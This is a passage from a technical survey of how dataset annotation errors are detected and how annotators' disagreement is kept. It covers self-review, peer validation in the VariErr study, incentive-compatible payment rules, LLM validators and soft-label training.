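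The second assumption is safer than the first, because an extra word is easier to notice than a plausible misreading. *On Improving Error & Quality in Crowdsourced Transcription* (Bastida, 2022), the transcript of a webinar, includes examples from Missouri death certificates. One volunteer typed "Nekvub Hewek", probably for "Melvin Jewel", with their right hand one key too far to the left. A reviewer would spot that without looking at the certificate. Another volunteer read "bland" as "blood", and a reviewer who saw that transcription first might well misread the handwriting the same way. A test made up of obvious errors would overestimate how many subtle ones a reviewer catches. Reusing annotators' real mistakes would give a better estimate.

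The number of planted errors also affects how precisely the test measures the catch rate. If a reviewer catches 70 out of 100, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 79%. In the earlier example, between 3.0% and 4.9% of the labels would then still be wrong after review, so the test could not establish whether peer review was close to matching a majority of three.

Planted errors test a reviewer only on items where the planted label is definitely wrong. Changing "no" to "yes" for the remark about the agent would not be a test, because a careful reviewer could approve either label.

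## Self-review: annotators reconsider their own labels

In self-review, annotators revisit their earlier labels and confirm, withdraw or change them. Nobody else has to learn the task, and each label remains the opinion of the person who gave it. Self-review takes three forms, and a changed label means something different in each.

- **Blind relabelling.** The annotator labels the item again after a delay, without seeing the earlier label. A different answer shows that the label was unstable. The annotator may have slipped on one occasion, may be torn between two readings, or may have changed their mind. Memory distorts the result, because someone who remembers answering "no" may repeat it without judging the item again.
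- **Looking again.** The annotator sees the item with their earlier label and decides whether to keep it. A change is a deliberate correction, so it is good evidence that the annotator no longer believes the first label. An unchanged label is weaker evidence, because people like to appear consistent and confirming takes less effort than rethinking.
- **Reconsidering after seeing what others said.** Other people's labels or reasons can expose mistakes that the annotator would never have noticed alone. But the annotator may also change a sound label because of social pressure, or because of the anchoring that affects peer reviewers.

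### How often annotators contradict themselves

Blind relabelling lets researchers measure intra-annotator agreement, which is how often a person gives the same item the same label twice. For *Consistency is Key* (2023, revised 2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported this measure. More than half of those were about machine translation.

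They then measured it themselves on four tasks. Crowdworkers judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence entailed another, and whether a word referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not). Each task had 50 items, which the workers labelled again two weeks later. Of the 30 people who started, 16 finished both rounds of every task.

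| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Reference | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 |

On average, the workers contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. Even the most consistent worker gave the same label only 81.5% of the time, so a few careless people can't explain the result. However, the researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so consistency on ordinary items is probably higher.

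*Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports much higher figures for a collection of medieval Latin documents. One annotator marked the grammar of the whole collection, which contains recurring stock phrases. Without a record of earlier decisions, the annotator gave repeated words the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and always linked them to the same word in the sentence. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently. It also warns that they don't show whether a second annotator would have made the same choices.

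The delay between rounds affects how consistently people relabel items. Most of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found either had people relabel items in the same session, when they could easily remember their answers, or did not give enough information to work out the delay. Two of the papers compared different delays, one ranging from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the delay grew.

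Fading memory could explain that, but annotators also learn. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies this by having people label the same texts before and after the main phase of a project. A changed label may then mean the annotator has become better at the task, in which case counting it as a slip would understate how careful they were.

### What inconsistency implies about disagreement with others

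If annotators' answers vary from one occasion to the next, they will sometimes disagree even if they think alike. Suppose annotator A calls a certain comment offensive 85% of the time. Two independent answers from A will match with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. If annotator B has the same tendency, A and B will also match 74.5% of the time, so they will disagree on about a quarter of such comments.

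In the data from Abercrombie and colleagues, people disagreed with each other on 33.3% of items and with themselves on 25.8%. Annotators with identical tendencies would disagree with each other as often as with themselves, so lasting differences between people add only the remaining 7.5 points. If some workers remembered their earlier answers, the 25.8% figure is too low and lasting differences add even less.

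When there are two labels, the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others equals the average squared difference between two annotators' probabilities of choosing a given label. For offensive language, the gap is 0.061. Taking the square root, two annotators typically differed by about 25 percentage points in how likely they were to call a comment offensive. This is a real difference in standards, but a single label from each person would be a poor way to detect it. An outvoted label is weak evidence of a minority view if the annotator might have chosen the other label on another day.

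Abercrombie and colleagues suggest diagnosing disputed items by checking whether annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier labels. If annotators repeat their own labels but differ from one another, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless.

The researchers tested this by having two experts classify items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts hardly agreed on the classes (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks), and the classes they settled on were not significantly related to either kind of agreement. The researchers had also expected lasting personal differences to matter more for offensiveness and sentiment than for the two linguistic tasks, but the largest gap was for entailment. Low self-agreement is therefore a reason to look at an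 item more closely, but it doesn't establish why people disagree about it.

### Looking again with and without help

Relabelling everything blind doubles the work, so it would be easier if annotators could just review their earlier answers. Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*, tested this with 196 crowdworkers, who matched photographs of birds to one of four similar species. The workers then saw each photograph again with their own answer and could change it. Half of them also saw an answer from one of the most accurate workers in the other half.

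Workers who saw only their own answer did not become significantly more accurate, but those who also saw a good worker's answer did, and they later scored higher on a final test without help. A second look gives no new information to someone who can't tell two species apart. The workers also earned a fixed amount, about $1, so they had little incentive to look carefully. In the study by Schaekermann and colleagues, crowdworkers who reconsidered their labels without any new information didn't detectably improve either.

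A second experiment used paintings by four artists. Workers who saw the correct answer improved, although Kobayashi and colleagues note that some may have copied it. Workers who saw a random answer did about as well as before. This is only weak evidence that people can resist bad advice, because the workers had identified only 36% of the paintings in an initial test, and a random choice among four artists is right 25% of the time. Copying a random answer on a tenth of the paintings would have lowered their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

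### Paying annotators to correct themselves

If a project shows workers other people's answers and pays only for final accuracy, the easiest strategy is to guess at first and then copy. Shah and Zhou (2016), in *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, designed a payment rule to prevent this for questions with two possible answers. The procedure works as follows:

1. The worker answers all the questions.
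2. Software compares each answer with a reference answer, which usually comes from other workers and may be wrong. If the two differ, the worker sees the reference answer and can keep their own answer or switch.
3. The project calculates the worker's pay from a few questions whose answers it already knows. These are scattered at random among the others, and the worker doesn't know which they are.

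The result on each of these known questions depends on whether the final answer was right and on whether the worker matched the reference at first, kept a different answer, or switched. The rule multiplies the results instead of adding them, which deters people from answering at random, according to *Millionaire* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018).

Because copying is so easy, the project sets a threshold T above 50%, and the rule should make workers switch only if they are more than T confident in the reference answer. Payments can produce such a threshold. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a worker earns $3 for keeping a correct answer, $1 for switching to a correct one, and nothing for a wrong answer. If the worker thinks the reference is right with probability p, switching earns p × $1 on average and keeping earns (1 − p) × $3, so switching pays more only if p is above 75%.

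The actual rule must also make it worthwhile to answer honestly in the first stage, which is harder. Shah and Zhou proved that when T is above 50%, no payment rule can reward honesty in both stages at every level of confidence. They therefore required honesty to pay best in the first stage only when a worker's confidence in an answer exceeds 50% by some margin, which depends on T. Many rules meet this requirement, so they added a "no-free-lunch" condition, under which someone who answers arbitrarily and copies the references earns nothing. They proved that exactly one rule satisfies this condition with the smallest possible margin.

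The theorem assumes that workers try to maximise their expected pay and that the known questions are in random positions. It holds regardless of the quality of the reference answers, but it guarantees only that honest answers maximise a worker's expected pay, not that the labels improve. A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the work, objected that nothing in the theory showed that careless mistakes would become rarer. Shah and Zhou replied that the rule gives workers a reason to fix mistakes they notice, and cited psychological research in which reminders to check helped people notice errors.

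The evidence for better labels comes from simulations. In one, labels from five workers who corrected themselves trained a more accurate classifier than labels from nine who did not. But the simulation assumed that the second stage reduces errors, so it can't show that real workers would correct themselves. Han and colleagues add that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing platform, did not support the procedure, and that wrong references could mislead workers. The bird and painting experiments used two stages with real workers, but the workers were paid a fixed amount, so the experiments did not test the payment rule.

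### Slips and stable misreadings

A slip is an accident, such as a misclick, that the annotator would recognise as a mistake if they saw it again. A stable misreading comes from something the annotator still believes, so they will probably repeat it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example of an annotator without medical knowledge who twice marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false.

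Suppose an annotator gets 10 of 100 labels wrong, six through slips and four by misreading a guideline. If self-review catches 80% of the slips and doesn't change any correct labels, it removes 4.8 slips on average. The annotator still confirms the other four wrong labels, because they apply the same mistaken rule again.

| Rounds of self-review | Slips left | Misreadings left | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
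| 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 4 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.05 |

The first round removes almost half of the errors, but further rounds remove few more, because the total can't fall below four. Misreadings make up 40% of the errors before self-review and 77% after one round. They may be harder to find afterwards, since the annotators have now confirmed them.

The benefit depends on the mix of errors. With two slips and eight misreadings, one round would leave 8.4 errors instead of 5.2. In the study of journal articles that Oortwijn and colleagues describe, more than two-thirds of the disagreements came from inconsistent labelling or slips. Annotators might have found many of these themselves, but they would probably have missed the rest.

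Annotators who misread a guideline usually need someone who doesn't share the misreading to point it out. In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 92 of the 153 "neutral" labels that failed validation were rejected by the annotator's peers but not by the annotator. Showing annotators a reference answer can also reveal a misreading, unless the people who supplied the answer misread the guideline too.

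### Minority labels that their authors still support

A majority vote discards any label that most annotators didn't choose, whereas self-review discards a label only if the annotator who chose it no longer supports it. If ten annotators split six to four for "no" on the remark "I'm just mad at my agent", the four who chose "yes" could review their labels. One might find that they misclicked, while the other three stand by "yes". The project can then keep those three "yes" labels alongside the "no" labels.

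This matters most when the minority applies a consistent standard. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites evidence that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowdworkers about what counts as hate speech.

Voting can also make a dataset's labels contradict each other. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different groups of annotators. If most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other do not, the dataset will mark one sentence as hate speech and the other as acceptable, even if every annotator would have treated the two sentences alike. Self-review keeps each person's labels separate, so their individual standards remain visible.

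If an annotator stands by a label after reconsidering it, the label is a considered opinion, but it may still rest on a mistake. The annotator who mistook 5 cents for 5 dollars in the item about newspaper preprints could reread it, make the same mistake and confirm the label.

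## Combining self-review and peer review to separate errors from valid variation

In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues that produced the VariErr dataset, four annotators reviewed both their own labels and each other's. One annotator, who had mistaken 5 cents for 5 dollars, later withdrew the resulting label. But annotators who review their own work tend to confirm a wrong label if they misread the item the same way again. Their peers may notice the misreading, but they may also reject a sound label because they don't share the view behind it.

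### Labels, reasons and validity judgments

The task was natural language inference, in which annotators label each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The 500 pairs came from ChaosNLI, an earlier collection in which 100 crowdworkers had labelled each pair. ChaosNLI contains only pairs on which at most three of five previous annotators had agreed, so disagreement is probably more common there than in ordinary data.

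In the first round, each annotator gave an item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. They could also answer "I don't know". The second round excluded those 331 answers, which left 1,933 reasons, each attached to a label.

The second round began at least a month later. Each annotator saw all the reasons for an item together, including their own, with no names attached. They answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to whether each reason made sense for the label. Four annotators each judged 1,933 reasons, for a total of 7,732 validity judgments.

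The judges did not have to say which label they would choose. Someone who takes "I'm just mad at my agent" to mean "no" can still accept a good reason for "yes". A minority label can therefore remain if other people find it reasonable, whereas in a vote on labels they would have to prefer it for it to remain.

The first round took each annotator about 26 hours and the second about 15, or 28 seconds per judgment. The total of 164 hours comes to about 20 minutes per item. Few projects could spend that long on each item in a large training set, but it is feasible for a test set of a few hundred items.

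### What counts as an error

Weber-Genzel and colleagues use three definitions:

- **Self-validated.** The author of a reason answers "yes" to it in the second round.
- **Peer-validated.** At least two of the other three annotators answer "yes" to it.
- **Error.** A label is an error if none of the reasons for it is self-validated.

The item about newspaper preprints ("as low as 5 or 6 cents" in the text, as much as $5 in the claim) shows how they work.

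| Label | Author | Reason | Author's judgment | Peers who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | D | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | no | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | A | The text gives only the lowest price | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | C | The text gives no maximum | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | B | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | no | 2 of 3 |

Everyone agrees that the entailment label is an error. The contradiction label is also an error, even though C and D accept the reason for it, because B was the only annotator who wrote that reason and then withdrew it. If C had written the same reason in the first round and stood by it, contradiction would have counted as valid variation.

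When the four annotators split evenly on a reason, peer validation keeps it only if its author now rejects it. If the author supports the reason, only one of the three peers does, so it fails. If the author rejects it, two of the three peers support it, so it passes.

This also affected an item whose first sentence says that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness and whose second says that they will be delighted by it. In the second round, A and B accepted only entailment, while C and D accepted only neutral. Self-validation keeps both labels, which seems right. Peer validation deletes entailment and keeps neutral only because A had originally written a reason for neutral and then rejected it. Counting all four judgments equally would avoid this problem.

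A's change of mind also shows a weakness of self-validation. A first wrote that it was unclear whether the students would be delighted, then rejected that reason and accepted B's argument that savouring implies delight. A may have been persuaded, but C and D still found the original reason sound. The error rule treats a withdrawn reason the same way whether its author noticed a mistake or came to prefer another annotator's reading.

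Cases like this are common among neutral labels. The study's totals imply that authors withdrew 61 neutral reasons and that peers accepted 35 of those. In contrast, peers rejected most of the entailment and contradiction reasons authors withdrew.

### How much the review removed

| | Before review | Self-validated | Peer-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
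| Different labels, added up over all items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Under the error rule, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. They made up 25% of the contradiction labels, 20% of the entailment labels and 6% of the neutral ones. Many items still had more than one valid label, so error explains only part of the disagreement.

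Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors of their own in 188 items (37.6%). Only 129 labels meet the definition of an error, so the 188 must include items without an erroneous label. It probably counts every item on which someone withdrew a reason, even if another annotator's reason for the same label kept it valid. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found at least one erroneous label in 117 of the 333 items that had several labels. About a quarter of all 500 items therefore have an erroneous label.

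Choi's count also suggests that limiting the second round to items with conflicting labels could save work. Weber-Genzel and colleagues would then have skipped a third of the items and missed at most 12 of the 129 errors. But the error rule is poor at finding mistakes on items without conflicting labels, because when all four annotators choose the same label, all four must withdraw their reasons before it counts as an error. In the study of Arabic posts by Ibrahim and colleagues, reviewers changed 23.5% of the labels on which both annotators had agreed.

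The rise in alpha is weak evidence of better labels, because part of it follows automatically from deleting rejected labels. In the newspaper item, self-review leaves only A's and C's neutral labels. B and D no longer have a label, and alpha normally skips missing labels, so the item counts as complete agreement. B and D do accept neutral here, but alpha would be the same if they didn't. Peer validation raises alpha further because it is a majority vote on reasons, which removes the labels that most peers don't accept.

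### Finding errors without asking the author

Few datasets come with a second round of judgments, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether methods that use other information could identify the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and they compared each ranking with the 129 errors.

They scored the rankings by average precision. This measure takes the share of labels up to that point that are errors at each true error in the list, and then averages those shares. If only the first and third labels are errors, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so average precision is 83%. A random order scores about 14.7%, the overall share of errors.

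| How the labels were ranked | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 14.7 |
| By a small classifier's confidence in each label during training | 22.8 |
| By GPT-4's scores for the reasons | 31.3 |
| By votes from 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 |
| By votes from the four annotators | 40.8 |
| By peers' "yes" judgments, averaged over a label's reasons | 42.2 |
| By peers' "yes" judgments, added up | 46.5 |
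| By the four annotators' votes, with GPT-4 breaking ties | 47.4 |
| By the four annotators' votes, with peer judgments breaking ties | 47.8 |
| By the four annotators' votes, with the 100 crowdworkers breaking ties | 49.8 |
| By the four annotators' votes, with the small classifier breaking ties | 50.4 |

The comparison favours the four annotators' votes, because a label counts as an error only if every reason for it is withdrawn. If annotators withdrew 11.4% of their reasons at random, a label with one reason would be an error 11.4% of the time, but a label with two reasons only 1.3% of the time. Vote counts would then predict errors even though the withdrawals were random. The crowdworkers' votes don't have this advantage, so their lower score doesn't establish that four trained people detect errors better than 100 untrained ones.

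The same problem affects the best result for peer judgments. A label with one reason can collect at most three "yes" judgments from peers, while a label with four reasons can collect twelve, so summing these judgments also counts votes. Averaging them instead removes most of that effect and lowers the score to 42.2%, barely above the score for the vote count alone.

GPT-4 was the strongest language model in the 2024 comparison. Among the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious, 46 were errors, compared with 47 for the peers, but the rest of its ranking was worse than theirs. In an example from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the model gives B's reason for contradiction in the newspaper item a score of 0.9 out of 1, as high as the better of the two neutral reasons. This score agrees with C and D, but it counts against the model under the error rule.

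The highest score came from combining the four annotators' votes with a small classifier, without peer judgments or written reasons. Four votes leave many ties, and the classifier breaks them by how much probability it gave each label while training on the data. This combination beat votes plus peer judgments by 2.6 points, a small difference with 129 errors, and the researchers compared several combinations on the same data. Still, a project that already has four labels per item can probably make a useful list of suspicious labels without a second round, then pay people to review only those.

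### Whether authors are good judges of their own labels

All these scores use the original annotator's second judgment as the ground truth. Of the 100 labels that peers doubted most, the original annotators had withdrawn 47 and stood by at least one reason for each of the other 53. Those 53 count as false alarms by the peers, but some may be mistakes that the original annotators missed.

The annotators' judgments of their own labels were not independent either, since they had just read their colleagues' reasons. Hiding names helps less in a group of four than in a large crowd. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to identify which VariErr annotator had written a label and its reason. It was right about 57% of the time from a single example, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from fifty examples by the same person.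 One annotator, for example, wrote longer reasons than the others, and another used more words such as "may" and "might". Unlike the classifier, the annotators had no examples labelled by author to learn from, but they could probably recognise some of their own reasons and may have favoured them.

All four also knew more about the task than most annotators. Three were master's students in computational linguistics, the fourth was the study's first author, and one of them had helped to design the procedure. Untrained crowdworkers might write vaguer reasons, which would be harder to judge.

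### Separating difficult items from strict annotators

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical way to examine who or what causes disagreement. They adapt a model that survey researchers use for answers that vary around a true value:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + annotator tendency + situational noise

Item difficulty affects every annotator. In the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", for instance, the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage talks. Annotator tendency stays with one person, as when someone without medical knowledge keeps misjudging medical claims. Situational noise changes from one occasion to the next, as when an annotator is tired.

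Because labels are categories, the terms add on the log-odds scale, the same scale as the voting weights for reliable annotators. Suppose the log-odds of a correct label are 2, a probability of 88%. If a difficult item lowers the log-odds by 1.5, the probability falls to 62%. If the annotator's tendency lowers them by another 1, it falls to 38%.

This version assumes one shared truth per item. The framework also allows individual truths, in which each annotator's true label is the shared reading plus a personal deviation. If one annotator always calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, one of them is repeatedly wrong under a shared truth, but both are right by their own standards under individual truths. With individual truths, an error is a label that the annotator who gave it would not endorse.

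Chew and colleagues applied the framework to VariErr in three analyses. The table shows how much variance each source contributed on the log-odds scale.

| Source of variation | Whether a label differs from the consensus | Whether an author rejects their own reason | Whether a judge accepts a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Author of the label | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Judge | n/a | n/a | 1.16 |
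| Particular pairing of author and judge | n/a | n/a | 0.23 |

In the first analysis, Chew and colleagues assume that each item has one correct label and take it to be the one whose reasons received the most "yes" judgments. Errors depended more on the item than on the annotator. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error, but this largely follows from the definitions. An item is ambiguous if judges accepted more than one label for it, and an annotator who chose an accepted label with fewer "yes" judgments counts as wrong.

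This analysis can't measure situational noise, such as the effects of tiredness or distraction, because nobody labelled an item twice. Chew and colleagues instead coded each label as right or wrong in two ways and treated the two codings as repeated measurements, but the difference between the codings doesn't measure those effects. The second coding also considers whether the annotator still accepted the reason for the label. Oddly, it marks a label as correct if it differs from the consensus and the annotator has rejected the reason. By that rule, D's entailment label in the newspaper item is correct.

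The second analysis assumes that each annotator has their own truth, and counts a label as an error if the annotator later rejected their own reason for it. Whether they rejected it depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. By the model's estimates, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own reasons. That share rises to 21% for an annotator one standard deviation more self-critical, and falls to 2% for one a standard deviation less self-critical.

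Annotators who reject more of their own reasons may have made more mistakes, or they may be stricter judges. The third analysis, which covers all the validity judgments, suggests they are stricter. There was almost no difference between authors (0.02), so judges found the four annotators' reasons about equally acceptable. The judges themselves differed widely in strictness. For a typical reason, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would answer "yes" 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would do so 97% of the time.

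If so, whether a label counts as an error depends partly on how strict its author is. Lenient authors leave their mistakes in the data, and strict ones may remove defensible labels. Strict peers would have a similar effect on peer validation. The size of these effects is uncertain because the estimates come from only four people. A project could check for them by comparing how often each annotator says "yes".

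Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better than a shared truth, but the third analysis gives that conclusion limited support. They had expected individual truths to produce large differences between authors and between particular pairings, and small differences between items. They found nearly the reverse, with 0.94 for items, 0.02 for authors and 0.23 for pairings. The pairings also include each annotator judging their own reasons, so a preference for one's own work could account for some of the 0.23. Chew and colleagues also count the large differences between judges as evidence for individual truths, but a judge who accepts fewer reasons of every kind doesn't necessarily read the items differently.

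The framework is more useful as a guide to collecting data. If annotators labeled some items twice, researchers could measure situational noise, and a larger group of annotators would give better estimates of how much individuals differ. If most of the disagreement then turns out to come from item difficulty, rewriting the guidelines or the items may help, but if it comes from stable differences between people, merging their labels discards information.

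### Training and testing on the reviewed labels

Removing the errors does not necessarily make the data better for training. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) trained two small classifiers on VariErr's original labels, and again after removing the labels that their own annotators had withdrawn. They tested how well the classifiers predicted how 100 crowdworkers had split on 550 other items. Removing the errors made the predictions worse. KL divergence, which measures the distance between predicted and actual label shares, rose from about 0.17 to 0.25 for both classifiers.

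The withdrawn labels may still have been invalid. Crowdworkers make mistakes too, so a classifier trained on data with some mistakes may match them better. Zuo and colleagues also gave each remaining label on an item equal weight. If an item loses one of its two labels, its target changes from 50/50 to 100/0, and KL divergence heavily penalises overconfident predictions. Even so, the cleaned labels may be better for testing whether a model gives a defensible answer.

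*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build systems that predict how annotators will disagree. VariErr was one of the four datasets, but the organisers used only its first-round labels, from before the annotators' review. A system could therefore gain points by predicting a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to predict what annotators will do, but less so if it is to predict which labels are defensible.

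### Language models as validators

Language models could make validation much cheaper. Zuo and colleagues had four open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, take over both rounds. Each model wrote as many distinct reasons as it could for every label, then scored its own reasons from 0 to 1. They counted a label as an error if all its reasons scored below a threshold.

The models gave reasons for nearly all three labels on every item, while the human annotators used an average of 1.76 labels per item. The models also scored reasons highly when they saw one at a time, with three of the four averaging at least 0.8. When they saw other reasons for the same item, the averages fell to between 0.38 and 0.73. Comparing reasons side by side, as the human judges did, seems to make a model score more strictly.

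The best configuration reached an average precision of 26.8%, compared with 46.5% for human peers. Part of the gap may arise because the human peers judged the reasons that annotators had given, whereas the models judged reasons they had generated themselves. If an annotator chose a defensible label for a bad reason, a model could supply a better reason and approve the label, even though Weber-Genzel and colleagues would count it as an error. This method tests whether a label can be defended rather than whether the annotator had a valid reason for it. Zuo and colleagues did not test whether models could judge the reasons that human annotators gave.

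Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they all approve the same bad labels. *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports on 14 models that checked the output of other language models. The 14 models unanimously recognised 58% of the valid labels, but only 2% of the invalid ones. They all missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, so no vote among them could have caught those.

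Newer models have a similar weakness, at least when they judge labels without written reasons. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on 348 pairs of English sentences. In each pair, the benchmark labels one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical. About 20 people had judged each pair, and on 19 pairs no more than half of them chose the sentence labeled grammatical.

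In choosing the better sentence, the models matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people. But a validator that approved every label would also have agreed with people on about 95% of the pairs, so this high agreement means little. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the labels that people did not support, while a single human judge caught 47%. These catch rates are based on nineteen pairs, too few for precise estimates. On a larger French dataset, the models came closer to a single judge, catching 38% to 46% of unsupported labels compared with the judge's 50%.

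Asking the models differently did not make them better than one person. When they rated each sentence separately, they caught 38% to 52% of the unsupported English labels but also rejected many good ones. When shown the benchmark's label and asked whether native speakers would agree, they caught 28% to 40%, again with more false alarms.

The validator models' false alarms also apparently fall on sentences that other models find difficult. Tang and Qu gave the English and French tests to ten other language models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the main validator rejected than on those it accepted. Deleting every rejected pair raised the tested models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. Removing the rejected pairs barely changed the models' ranking, but it made all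 of them look more capable than they were.

A model's disagreement with a label can still be useful if a person makes the decision. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* finds that language models agree with people less often on texts where people agree less with each other, so a model's disagreement may point to ambiguity instead of a mistake. It proposes sending texts on which several models disagree to human reviewers. This focuses reviewers on difficult cases but misses bad labels that all the models agree with, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the rest.

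## Keeping the disagreement instead of resolving it

An item can still have two valid labels after its labels are checked for errors, as with the reply "I'm just mad at my agent". Recording only one of them treats a reasonable reading as a mistake. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the same argument about a photograph that could show a cat or a dog. Training a model on a single label teaches it to be certain about items that people are unsure about.

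Perspectivism is the view that datasets should keep each annotator's label, and that developers should train and test models on these labels without merging them first. Its critics reply that raw labels also contain mistakes, and that many decisions need one answer.

### Scoring a model against a split

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each label. Suppose that 60% of annotators answer "no" to an item and 40% answer "yes". A model that gives "no" a probability of 90% is correct by majority vote, and so is one that gives it 60%. Cross-entropy tells them apart:

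cross-entropy = −(sum over the labels of: annotators' share × log of the model's probability)

For the first model, this is 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.98. Lower is better, and most of the penalty comes from the model giving only 10% probability to an answer that 40% of people chose.

| Model's prediction (no / yes) | By majority vote | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | correct | 0.67 | 0 |
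| 90 / 10 | correct | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 30 / 70 | wrong | 0.87 | 0.6 |

Even a perfect prediction scores 0.67, because cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the annotators' answers. Scores from two datasets are therefore not comparable if annotators disagreed more on one of them. Cross-entropy can also give different scores to predictions that are equally far from the annotators' split. The second and third predictions are both 30 points away, but the third scores better even though it favours the less popular answer.

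Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) used cross-entropy to rank systems in a competition on learning from disagreement, and acknowledged both problems in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*. For the 2025 competition, Leonardelli and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are, so if the actual rating is 6, predicting 5 is penalized less than predicting 1.

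### Training on soft labels

Developers can train a model by minimising its cross-entropy with the soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a simpler alternative in which one of the annotators' votes is drawn at random as the item's label on each pass through the data. On the 60/40 item, a model that gives "no" a probability of 0.90 is 0.30 too high. If the draw is "yes", training pushes "no" down with a strength of 0.90, and if it is "no", training pushes it up with a strength of 0.10. The average push is 0.4 × 0.90 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30 downwards, the same as with the soft label, although the individual steps are noisier.

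Soft labels can improve a model even at predicting the majority's answer. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) tested this on ambiguous images of digits that people had relabelled. Replacing the new majority labels with soft labels raised accuracy at predicting the annotators' most common answer by 4.0 to 7.1 points. The gain was smaller on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose labels were already reliable.

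The evidence from text is less clear. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect hate speech, abuse of chatbots, irony and the stance of news articles. They measured macro-F1, which averages F1 scores across classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Soft labels beat majority labels in seven of eight comparisons.

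The largest gain from soft labels was on hate speech, where BERT's score rose from 47.8 to 71.0. But about 91% of the posts in that dataset are not hateful, and a model that labeled every post not hateful would also score 47.8. The model trained on majority labels had apparently learned nothing, so most of this gain probably reflects its failed training. The gains on irony were 2.6 and 4.2 points. Soft labels scored lower in only one case, RoBERTa on abusive messages, with 49.0 against 61.2 for majority labels. In all eight comparisons, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' actual split, as expected of models trained to match it.

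### One output per annotator

A soft label shows how many annotators disagree, but not which ones. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept that information by giving a model a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share the part of the network that processes the text, so the model can learn about language from everyone's labels and about each annotator from their own.

They tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with at least three labels on most posts. The model predicted all 18 annotators' labels and took a majority vote to get a single answer. It had an F1 score of 59.5 and took 22 minutes to train, compared with 57.3 and 20 minutes for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models, one per annotator, took 158 minutes to train and scored only 53.5 because some annotators had labelled too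 few posts.

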